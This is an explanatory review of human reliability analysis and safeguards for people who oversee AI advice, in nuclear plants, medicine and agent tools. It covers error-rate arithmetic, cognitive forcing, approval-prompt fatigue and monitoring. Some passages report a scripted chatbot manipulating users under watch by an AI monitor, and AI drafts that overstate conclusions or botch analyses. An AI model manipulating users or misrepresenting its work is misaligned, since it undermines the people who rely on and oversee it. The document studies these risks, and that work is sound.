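*Human Reliability Analysis*, a page in a research wiki on AI advice for nuclear operators, proposes three new human failure events: following wrong advice, overriding right advice, and failing to notice that the AI has made something up. The third overlaps with the first. If an operator opens a valve because the AI cited an invented step in a procedure, she has both missed a fabrication and followed wrong advice, so an analyst who adds the two probabilities counts one error twice. A separate event for missed fabrications makes sense only when the fabrication does harm of its own, for example when the advice is right but an invented reading ends up in the plant's log.

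Another wiki page, *Performance Shaping Factors*, suggests factors that would raise or lower the probability of these events. They include the AI's reliability at the task, how well the operator's trust matches that reliability, and how clear and specific the advice is. A wrong instruction to close a particular valve is more dangerous than a vague remark about pressure, because the operator can act on it at once.

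The wiki's *Report 5* tries out three existing methods on AI-assisted work and concludes that all of them need changes. ATHEANA would have the analyst look for situations in which the AI makes a wrong action seem right. The wiki favours IDHEAS-ECA, on the grounds that it already covers teamwork, so an analyst could model the AI as another member of the crew. Its page on *IDHEAS-ECA* assigns a new failure to each of four mental functions:

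| Function | Proposed failure |
|---|---|
| Detection | The operator ignores a real warning after too many trivial ones |
| Understanding | She misjudges what the AI is doing or how sure it is |
| Decision-making | She follows wrong advice without her own evaluation |
| Teamwork | She and the AI disagree, and she gives in or dismisses it without finding out why |

The teamwork proposal is weak because the teamwork function in IDHEAS-ECA covers coordination between teams, such as a control room and technicians elsewhere in the plant, and an AI on the operator's own screen is not another team. An analyst would have to redefine the function, and would then have no reason to use error figures that came from human teams. The other three failures fit the method without changes.

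In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), of Norway's Halden Project, suspects that AI may add no failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation. Bye argues that human reliability depends on a person's role in relation to the technology, not on how engineers built it, so methods that start from the person should still work.

Bye is mostly right about the list of failures, since pilots were following false alarms and misunderstanding their autopilots long before language models existed. But the same failure can have a different probability when the system is a language model. Bye notes that a model that is right 94% of the time may be good enough elsewhere, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million, and a 6% error rate is about 60,000 times that. An operator checking such a model has a different job from one checking a pump controller that almost never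 fails, even if both can make mistakes by trusting the system too much.

### Listing the errors with SHERPA

An analyst can identify possible errors without calculating their probabilities. In SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), which David Embrey published in 1986, the analyst breaks a job into small steps and classifies each as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each class has a short list of possible errors. Someone can omit a check, for instance, or check the wrong thing. For every plausible error, the analyst records its consequences, whether a later step would reveal it, roughly how likely it is, and what might prevent it.

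Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* proposes extending SHERPA to tasks that people and AI systems share. Its author, Dominic Furniss, works for Human Reliability Associates, a consultancy that offers this kind of analysis, and he drafted the article with the AI model Claude. In his example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With an AI, the three steps become seven, and his table lists one possible failure for each.

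| Step | Who | Possible failure | Where someone might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the reading | AI | Misses a deviation | Only if the operator still looks at the gauge |
| 2. Alert the operator | AI | Recommends the wrong adjustment | Step 3 |
| 3. Review the recommendation | Operator | Accepts it without opening the readings | Step 6 |
| 4. Confirm or override | Operator | Overrides a right recommendation | Step 6 |
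| 5. Adjust the valve | AI | Moves it too far | Step 6 |
| 6. Monitor the result | Operator | Looks away because it usually works | Step 7 |
| 7. Review the log and approve | Supervisor | Approves without reading | Nowhere |

Three different failures depend on step 6 for recovery, and complacency is likely at that step. The analyst found this without estimating any numbers, and a designer could now add another way to detect a wrongly set valve.

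Furniss insists that the analyst should first learn how people actually do the job. He had studied an intensive care unit where nurses sometimes gave urgent medicines without a prescription because no doctor was available. This broke the hospital's rules, but when the nurse was experienced and the drug fairly harmless, waiting could be riskier. An AI designed around the written rules might have blocked the nurses. The nurses did not want the practice built into the new system, or even mentioned to managers, who they thought would stop it. An analyst who had read only the rules would have listed a violation and missed the delay in treatment that the new system could cause.

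The extension is a proposal, and Furniss reports no trial in which it found errors that ordinary SHERPA missed. The extension also gives the analyst no way to estimate how often the AI in steps 1, 2 and 5 will fail.

### A causal model of a crash

Phoenix, a newer HRA method, focuses more on why people fail. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) applied it to the loss of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019. Soon after take-off, a faulty sensor measured the angle of the airflow as 74.5 degrees, while the sensor on the other side never read above 15.3. A program called MCAS, which used only the faulty sensor, pushed the nose down twice before the pilots cut the electric power to the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS was moving. But they had left the automatic throttle on, and the aircraft was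 flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail stopped them from turning the wheel that moves the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft went into a dive it could not recover from.

Jafarli and Al-Douri built a tree of five tasks from the checklist for this emergency, such as turning off the automatic throttle and trimming the aircraft by hand. They found eight human failure events and traced them to 13 occurrences of seven failure modes. Nine of the 13 involved carrying out an action, three involved deciding and one involved gathering information.

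They then built Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Poor training, for example, affects the crew's skills, which affect the chance of a wrong action. The base probability of holding the control column incorrectly was 0.00029, and high stress and degraded attention raised it to 0.0008.

HEART could have produced a similar increase by multiplication, but a network also lets the analyst reason from effects back to causes. Suppose that pilots are badly stressed and distracted in one emergency out of five. The average probability of this error is then 0.2 × 0.0008 + 0.8 × 0.00029 = 0.000392. If the error occurs, the chance that stress and distraction were present is 0.00016 / 0.000392, or 41%, up from 20%. An airline could use results like this to decide whether to work on stress or on something else.

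The analysis doesn't include the probability that the sensor or MCAS will fail, and Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the failure modes and error rates of AI systems to future work. MCAS was also barely an AI. It followed fixed rules and moved the tail automatically, so the pilots never had a recommendation to accept or reject. The model treats Boeing's decisions to rely on one sensor and to leave MCAS out of the pilots' training only as conditions that affected the crew, if it includes them at all. Read and colleagues criticize this kind of narrow focus. One crash also can't show whether 0.0008 is right, especially since the crew succeeded in holding the column.

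### Four branches

An analyst who wants to include the AI's errors can give them their own branch. *PSA Integration*, another page of the nuclear wiki, splits each decision twice: the AI is right or wrong, and the operator follows or overrides it. Suppose that an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and that its users follow wrong advice 70% of the time and override right advice 5% of the time. Suppose also that overriding wrong advice always leads to a right result, and overriding right advice to a wrong one. In 10,000 decisions, this happens:

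| AI | User | Calculation | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 0.95 × 0.95 | 9,025 | Right |
| Right | Overrides | 0.95 × 0.05 | 475 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Follows | 0.05 × 0.70 | 350 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Overrides | 0.05 × 0.30 | 150 | Right |

Users and the AI together make 825 errors, a rate of 8.25%, while the AI alone would make 500. Users correct 150 of the AI's errors but introduce 475 by overriding right advice. Right advice is so common that rejecting even a small share of it adds many errors. If users overrode it only 1% of the time, they would introduce 95 errors, and the joint error rate would be 4.45%, slightly lower than the AI's alone.

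The general formula, where a is the AI's error rate, f the chance of following wrong advice and o the chance of overriding right advice, is:

joint error = a × f + (1 − a) × o

Users are wrong as often as the AI when their rate of wrongful overrides, o, equals a × (1 − f) / (1 − a). Here that is 0.015 / 0.95, or about 1.6%. This break-even rate falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If users still follow 70% of wrong advice, it is 7.5% for an AI that is wrong 20% of the time and 0.3% for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

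A rate of 8.25% does not necessarily justify removing the users or the AI. If doctors working alone would be wrong 15% of the time, the AI has nearly halved their errors. The formula also counts all errors equally, although an unnecessary scan does less harm than a missed blood clot. And it generously assumes that a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis always finds the right one. If she replaces it with another wrong one half of the time, the joint rate rises to 9%.

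The same pattern can occur in real data. In the dermatology test, the physicians' final answers were wrong in 66% of the cases the AI got wrong and 10% of the cases it got right, which is why they did worse than the AI alone.

*PSA Integration* reports that the AI's reliability and people's readiness to follow it without thinking contribute most to the uncertainty in such models. That conclusion depends on the wiki's illustrative values. In the example above, one more percentage point of wrongful overrides adds 0.95 points to the joint error rate, an extra point of AI error adds 0.65, and an extra point of following wrong advice adds 0.05. An analyst who studied only automation bias would therefore miss the two inputs with larger effects per point, though automation bias probably has the widest range of plausible values.

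The same omission affects the wiki's advice on what to do without data, which is to assume pessimistic values and see whether the AI still helps. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and users always follow its wrong advice. If users also override 5% of its correct advice, the joint error rate is 14.5%, which seems comfortably better than the 20% they would get wrong alone. But if they could override as much as 10% of its correct advice, the joint error rate could reach 19%, which removes almost all of the benefit. The test therefore needs pessimistic values for all three inputs, including the rate of wrongful overrides.

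THERP and SPAR-H both have levels between independence and full dependence, although the wiki states that existing models handle dependence badly because a user's reliance on the AI falls between the two. If a user working alone would make a certain error 40% of the time, high dependence gives (1 + 0.4) / 2, which is the 70% in the example. However, the formulas cannot describe a user who turns the AI's success into a failure, and these cases made up 475 of the 825 errors.

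### Why the rates move

The values of a, f and o depend on the cases as well as on the users and the software, though the calculation treats them as fixed. Suppose four cases in five are easy, and the AI is wrong on 1% of the easy cases and 21% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is still 5%. If users behave the same way on both, the joint error rate is 5.65% on the easy cases, far worse than the AI alone, and 18.65% on the hard ones, better than the AI alone. The overall joint rate of 8.25% does not show that users help on the hard cases. A specialist clinic that saw only hard cases would get the wrong answer from a table based on ordinary ones.

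The rates also change over time. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, expects a tool that is right 95% of the time to do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. He writes about nuclear regulators, whose reviews take months, and thinks people may grow used to a tool over months or years. He says there is little direct evidence from such work yet.

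Growing trust in an AI can reduce errors at first but increase them if the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose that after a year the users follow 90% of wrong advice but override only 1% of right advice. Their joint error rate falls from 8.25% to 5.45%, so a hospital that measured only that year would conclude that its staff were improving. Then the supplier changes the model, or the mix of patients changes, and the AI is wrong 30% of the time. The users now make errors in 27.7% of cases, compared with 24.5% if they had kept their old habits.

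A calculation that changes one rate and holds the others fixed may be wrong, because a measure that lowers one rate can raise another. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a stern warning about it might cut how often users follow its wrong advice from 70% to 50% but raise how often they override its correct advice from 5% to 7%. The users' overall error rate would then rise from 8.25% to 9.15%.

### The missing data

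The nuclear wiki labels all its numbers illustrative. *Report 5* says that no data from evaluations of AI in nuclear work existed as of April 2026, and *Human Reliability Analysis* says the same of error rates for operators advised by language models. Medicine has more experiments, but nobody knows how well the error rates they found apply to a hospital ward at night.

Researchers did test older forms of machine advice on operators. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at Halden in which a Japanese program that diagnosed faults by fixed rules improved operators' diagnoses in a full-scope simulator. An average improvement doesn't show what operators did when the program was wrong, so it can't provide the rates required for the tree. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* explains why such advice could help or hinder operators.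 They may have too little to do if they only have to follow advice, or too much if they have to understand and check yet another system.

Methods for collecting better figures already exist. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) draws on two programmes. In South Korea, researchers collected 165 training records from licensed crews in full-scope simulators of a digital control room, covering 20 scenarios over three years. They sorted what the crews did into 22 types of task, such as reading a value or comparing two, so that they could compare the number of errors with the number of opportunities for error. Idaho National Laboratory uses simplified simulators and students, who are easier to recruit. The paper uses the data to study automation, self-checking and checking by colleagues. A similar programme could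 add a task such as judging an AI's recommendation.

Such a study would need to test crews without AI, with correct AI advice and with wrong AI advice, and record whether they looked at the instruments before deciding. It should also vary the kind of mistake the AI makes, as Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) did in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, using a simulated drone task with an imperfect aid that warned of collisions.

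To measure a 70% rate of following wrong advice to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 80 pieces of wrong advice, even if every response is independent of the others. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they need about 1,600 pieces of advice in total. That would also let them measure a 5% rate of wrongful overrides to within about one point, which is barely precise enough when the break-even rate is 1.6%. Researchers could save time by making the AI wrong half the time, but the crews would soon notice and stop trusting it, and the study would then measure how people treat a bad AI. The best compromise is probably to let crews train with a reliable AI for weeks and give each crew very few wrong answers, late in the study. With 165 sessions and one wrong answer in each, the margin of error for the rate of following wrong advice would be about seven points.

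If such studies take place, their results have somewhere to go, because the NRC intends to keep expanding IDHEAS-DATA as new data appear.

### When a language model drafts the analysis

The analysts themselves have started to take advice from AI. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two versions of a nuclear accident in which a steam generator tube breaks, and then to analyse the operators' possible errors with IDHEAS-ECA. They gave it no plant documents. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

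The accident scenarios were technically coherent, with believable procedures and instrument readings, although some of the settings may have come from different plants. The analysis was much worse. It began with a list of human failure events and skipped the earlier steps, including describing what the operators do and setting out the timeline. It listed six events, but the experts said that two of them should be combined and that two others were already part of that combined event. It rated some conditions as positive, which the method doesn't allow, and named the "dominant" failures before anyone had calculated a probability. It also called the fifth mental function "teamwork", as the wiki does. The experts said it should be coordination between teams, which such an accident typically doesn't require.

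Mistakes like these can change the answer. If cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure are one event with a probability of 0.01, an analyst who enters them as two independent events and adds their probabilities gets 0.02. The reviewers caught the problems because they knew the method well. A plant engineer who uses it once a year would be much less likely to notice that the timeline was missing from a tidy document with the right headings and realistic valve names.

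This was one test of one model, which newer ones have since replaced. Hildebrandt and Arigi did not have a human analyst draft the same case for comparison, and human analysts also disagree by a factor of ten or more. But other tests suggest the problem is wider. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites one in which about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA analysis needed correction, and another in which only 19–37% of the hazard scenarios from four leading models were valid.

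Siddique is more worried about hazards that never enter the analysis than about wrong entries, which reviewers can see and correct. Someone who starts from an AI's draft tends to search within its categories, to spend her time checking what is there, and to doubt herself when she thinks of a danger that the draft lacks. Managers who have watched the AI finish in minutes may also give her less time. Siddique multiplies these four effects together, so if each left her with 80% of her ability to find hazards, she would keep about 41%. The structure of the calculation is plausible, but he has not measured any of the effects, and his figure for the time analysts spend checking the draft (60–70%) is an estimate.

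He would have the analyst write her own list of hazards before asking the AI what is missing. Bye came close to this by accident when he had the abstract of his paper ready and asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the rest. Copilot's draft included the conclusion that AI redefines the limits within which a nuclear plant operates, a claim Bye had only meant to discuss. He decided he disagreed, threw the draft away and wrote the paper himself. He could compare the draft with decades of experience, which a junior analyst would not have.

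Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes tighter control over the drafting. The AI would complete one step of the method at a time, cite an approved source for every claim about the plant, and stop if a document is missing. A second AI could then challenge each step. Hildebrandt has not yet tested whether this reduces errors. He acknowledges that software can check that every rating has a source but not that the source justifies the rating, that a completed form may make weak evidence look strong, and that two copies of the same model may overlook the same thing.

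## Which safeguards help users catch an AI's errors?

A hospital can try to reduce its doctors' errors even if it can't calculate how often they occur. Some safeguards are cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept an output. One example is Siddique's advice to list the hazards before asking an AI what is missing. Other safeguards give people something to check the output against, such as an explanation or a source. Still others, such as training and accountability, are meant to change people's habits.

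### Answering before the AI does

Forcing functions are meant to reduce commission errors, in which people act on a wrong output. People who see the AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, as the pathologists did when they estimated tumour cells. If they commit to their own answer first, they have a reason to look again when the AI disagrees.

In the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

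When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. People without any AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

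People found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy hard thinking. Participants who liked a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer could therefore pick the one that helps them least in catching errors.

Newer tests are less encouraging. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI helping them was 96% accurate, but lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten. Half of the participants had to give their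 own answer before seeing the AI's.

On the last ten recordings, participants who had answered first got 52.1% right, and those who had seen the AI's answer first got 64.6%. With 24 people in each group, a gap this size in one block could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted. The participants' unaided answers did not get worse over the session, so some participants must have changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

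A user who disagrees with an AI knows that one of them is wrong, but not which. These participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led the participants to doubt themselves. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

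How well forcing works may also depend on which question people have to answer. In a 2026 preprint, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. They had put an error into three of the plans. After a first look, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified assumptions overlooked errors least often, and the group that only answered "what if" questions overlooked them most often.

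The abstract says that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the only statistically significant difference was between the group that answered those questions and the group that answered the "what if" questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions to answer. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a safeguard by its popularity.

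Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing functions did not help 373 people making decisions about mental health emergencies with a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. Researchers have also mostly tested these strategies within single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. A doctor who must type a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could learn within a week to type the first thing that comes to mind.

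### Why caution can lower accuracy

Forcing helped people considerably when the simulated AI was wrong about the meals, but it barely changed their overall accuracy. They found the right ingredient in 57% of all cases with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was right three times out of four, these averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at about 67% instead of 72%. Forcing made them more likely to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

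These figures are rough, and the five-point loss could be chance. If it is real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 / 24). With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. It might still be worthwhile if the AI's errors were much more harmful than the errors people introduce.

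A safeguard that makes people warier of everything an AI produces leads them to reject more good advice along with the bad. Users can avoid this trade-off only if the safeguard helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In one breast screening study, people were warier of an AI than of a colleague. Two readers normally assess each mammogram, but in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first. After a wrong first opinion, the odds that the second reader would reach the correct decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. But the second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms, which the second readers' extra scepticism only partly offset.

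### Explanations, doubt and sources

Explanations have so far rarely helped users catch an AI's errors. When Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians a biased model, explanations barely helped. Stein reports that the model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

A possible reason is that checking an explanation is often as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes a study of how people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. In five experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.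 A user can quickly see whether a line drawn through a maze hits a wall, but checking a long written list of turns is almost as much work as solving the maze without help.

The night-shift doctor needed an explanation of the first kind. If the software had listed the cough and fast pulse as reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, the list would have been accurate, but she would still have missed the clot. A list of findings that pneumonia does not explain, with the swollen calf at the top, would have taken her seconds to read.

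A safeguard can also combine explanations with cognitive forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave participants only part of an explanation, so that participants had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. Participants could check their answers in both tasks without outside knowledge, so the result may not apply to a layperson with a medical question.

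Statements of doubt are meant to show people which answers to check. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues published an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Less personal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. In the experiment with meals, one version showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, but people did no better than with the explanation alone.

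The value of an AI's expressed doubt depends on how well it matches the AI's errors. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong, and expresses doubt about 20. If eight of the ten errors are among those 20, a user who checks only the doubtful answers finds 80% of the errors with a fifth of the work of checking them all. If the AI's doubts were random, she would find about two of the errors.

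Even well-placed doubt can lead a user to discard right answers and miss wrong ones. If she is too busy to check and rejects all 20 doubtful answers, she avoids eight wrong answers but also loses 12 right ones. She may also stop checking the other 80, two of which are wrong. That would be an omission error like the one with the missing allergy warning, this time prompted by a missing expression of doubt.

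Links to evidence should help most with invented facts, because a lawyer who opens the link finds out at once that the case doesn't exist. They help less when the source is real but doesn't support the claim. In the dermatology test, physicians gave up correct answers far more often when they thought a source backed the AI's wrong answer. All the physicians had seen sources, so the test could not show whether they would have done better without sources.

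In medical imaging, the equivalent of a link is often a heatmap that colours the part of a scan that influenced the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heatmap neither proves that the model's reasoning was sound nor prevents overreliance.

Developers can also have the AI describe a case instead of recommending what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. However, a flag probably also has less influence when the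 AI is right and the person is wrong.

### Training and accountability

Letting people experience an AI's failure has more effect than warning them that it can fail. In 2008 Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the rest, but still did not check everything they should have. The training mainly targets complacency, since people who have seen the aid fail know why they are checking it.

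Stein describes what can happen without such training. In Iraq in 2003, the crews of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis partly blamed training that had not stressed independent checks of the system's classifications. The crews had little practice in questioning those classifications, though we can't tell from the accidents alone whether better training would have saved the aircraft.

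*Automation Bias*, a page in the wiki on AI advice for nuclear operators, recommends showing trainees examples of language models inventing facts, agreeing too readily and giving vague answers, but it reports no trial of this training. The choice of examples would matter, because a few bizarre failures were enough to put parents off a parenting chatbot that was usually right. Trainers would also have to replace the examples with each new model, or staff would learn to look for errors that the new model no longer makes.

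Accountability can give people a reason to look at the evidence themselves, because they expect to justify their decisions, but its effect depends on what they have to justify. In a 2000 experiment with students, Skitka's group found that accountability for accuracy or overall performance reduced errors, while accountability for other parts of the job did not have the same effect. A hospital that holds its doctors accountable mainly for the number of patients they see may therefore get faster work and no extra checking.

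Stein distinguishes accountability that people feel from mere compliance with a procedure. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues and a manager will also sign may assume that one of them has checked. Stein cites experiments in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

Accountability can also make people more likely to follow the AI. A doctor will find it hard to defend overriding the AI's correct diagnosis, but if she follows a wrong one, she can say that she used the hospital's approved system. If a hospital punishes doctors more severely for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly following it, they have good reason to follow it even when they doubt it.

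### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Many AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, ask for permission before they delete a file or run a command. These requests are meant to let users catch the agent's errors before they do harm. But if almost every request is harmless, Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts that people will soon read the requests less carefully.

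Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. In a separate analysis, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

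A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve exactly that share. Judging carelessness requires knowing how many harmful requests users approve, which the overall approval rate doesn't show.

Older kinds of warnings provide better evidence that attention fades. In a study published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues observed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones, and the users heeded the permission warnings less and less. Their attention faded more slowly when the warnings kept changing in appearance. In medicine, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The wiki's page on *Automation Bias* describes a similar danger, in which operators stop reading advice that is always vague and miss the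 one message that matters.

One remedy is to ask people to review an AI's outputs less often. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a system that writes medication instructions for patients and sends only the risky ones to a person. Automatic checks look for text that is hard to read, a dose that contradicts the patient's records, or a missing safety warning. If a check fails, a reviewer has to approve or correct the text before the patient sees it. A supervisor monitors how often texts need review, and the developers adjust the rules if reviewers keep overruling them. Jerry and colleagues built the system but have not tested it with users.

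Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one is harmful. A user who sees all 100 skims them and catches the harmful one 30% of the time. If a filter automatically approves 90 harmless requests, she has only ten to read and catches 70% of the harmful requests she sees. If the filter also approves one in five harmful requests by mistake, she catches 56% overall (0.8 × 70%), nearly twice as many as without the filter. If it approves three in five, she catches only 28%, slightly fewer than without it. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own before it stopped showing users any requests.

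*AI Watchdog* suggests that a well-timed warning can help users without demanding much from them. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as an overpriced hotel with a low rating. People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without warnings, and 53.7% of the time when a second AI monitored the conversation and displayed a warning at the moment of manipulation. Making people write a response to the warning had no detectable extra benefit.

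Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the written response. The chatbot was scripted to be manipulative, whereas most wrong advice is unintentional and harder for a monitor to recognise. Even with these scripted tricks, the monitor's judgments matched the script only about 80% of the time. Each participant saw just a few warnings, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read them after a month.

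### Stein's controls for slow reviews

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but some experts use AI on reviews that take months. Stein proposes five controls for staff who review nuclear plant safety. The table gives the main evidence for each.

| Control | What it requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | A qualified reviewer judges important findings before seeing the AI's | Experiments with mixed results |
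| Visible uncertainty and limits | Each conclusion comes with its assumptions and known weak points | Short experiments with mixed results |
| Traceability | Every finding links to its source document and the rule it relies on | Mostly reasoning |
| Manual exercises | Staff do some reviews without AI | Analogy with pilots' practice for automation failures |
| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgement, and managers track how staff use the AI | Experiments for accountability, reasoning for monitoring |

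Nobody has tested the five controls together on slow reviews, and Stein presents the proposal as a precaution. The evidence is weakest for the manual exercises. The Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with the idea that skills fade when people use AI, but it did not test whether regular practice without AI preserves them.

Stein would limit independent verification to findings that matter for safety, because doing everything twice would cancel the time the AI saves. Traceability can help organisations find repeated errors. If the AI misreads a standard in the same way in 30 applications, an organisation that can search by source may notice the pattern, while a reviewer who sees only one of them probably won't. Stein also wants organisations to make reviewers write down their doubts and to protect those who disagree with the AI, since few people will speak up if it delays a project and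 annoys their manager.

The monitoring would cover how often staff accept or change the AI's findings, how often they record a disagreement, how thoroughly they check, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. Acceptance rates alone are ambiguous. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of its findings and reviewers correct 60% of the errors, so they change 6% of all findings. A year later they change only 3%. The reviewers may have become less vigilant and now correct only 30% of the errors, or the supplier may have halved the AI's error rate. Inserted errors can help distinguish the two explanations, because the organisation knows how many it inserted and can measure the share that reviewers catch.

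Airport security software tests screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Organisations could test safety reviewers in a similar way, by inserting errors into the documents they check. To have a good chance of noticing that reviewers had gone from catching 80% of errors to catching 60%, an organisation would need about 80 inserted errors before the fall and 80 after it. A single reviewer who handles a few large documents a year will never see that many, so managers would have to pool results across staff. They would also need a reliable way to remove every inserted error that nobody caught.

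Hospitals could collect similar figures more easily, because their doctors make many more decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and looking at changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. This requires doctors to decide before seeing the AI's result, at least in a sample of cases, which would take some of their time.

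### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or some medical uses, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

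For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even when they work separately, the AI's suggestion can mislead both if they see it before they look at the pictures. Their judgments are then dependent in the way Swain and Guttmann described.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

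The Act's AI literacy duty originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. In 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments should merely encourage this. Even a strict duty might do little to prevent automation bias, since a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from it.

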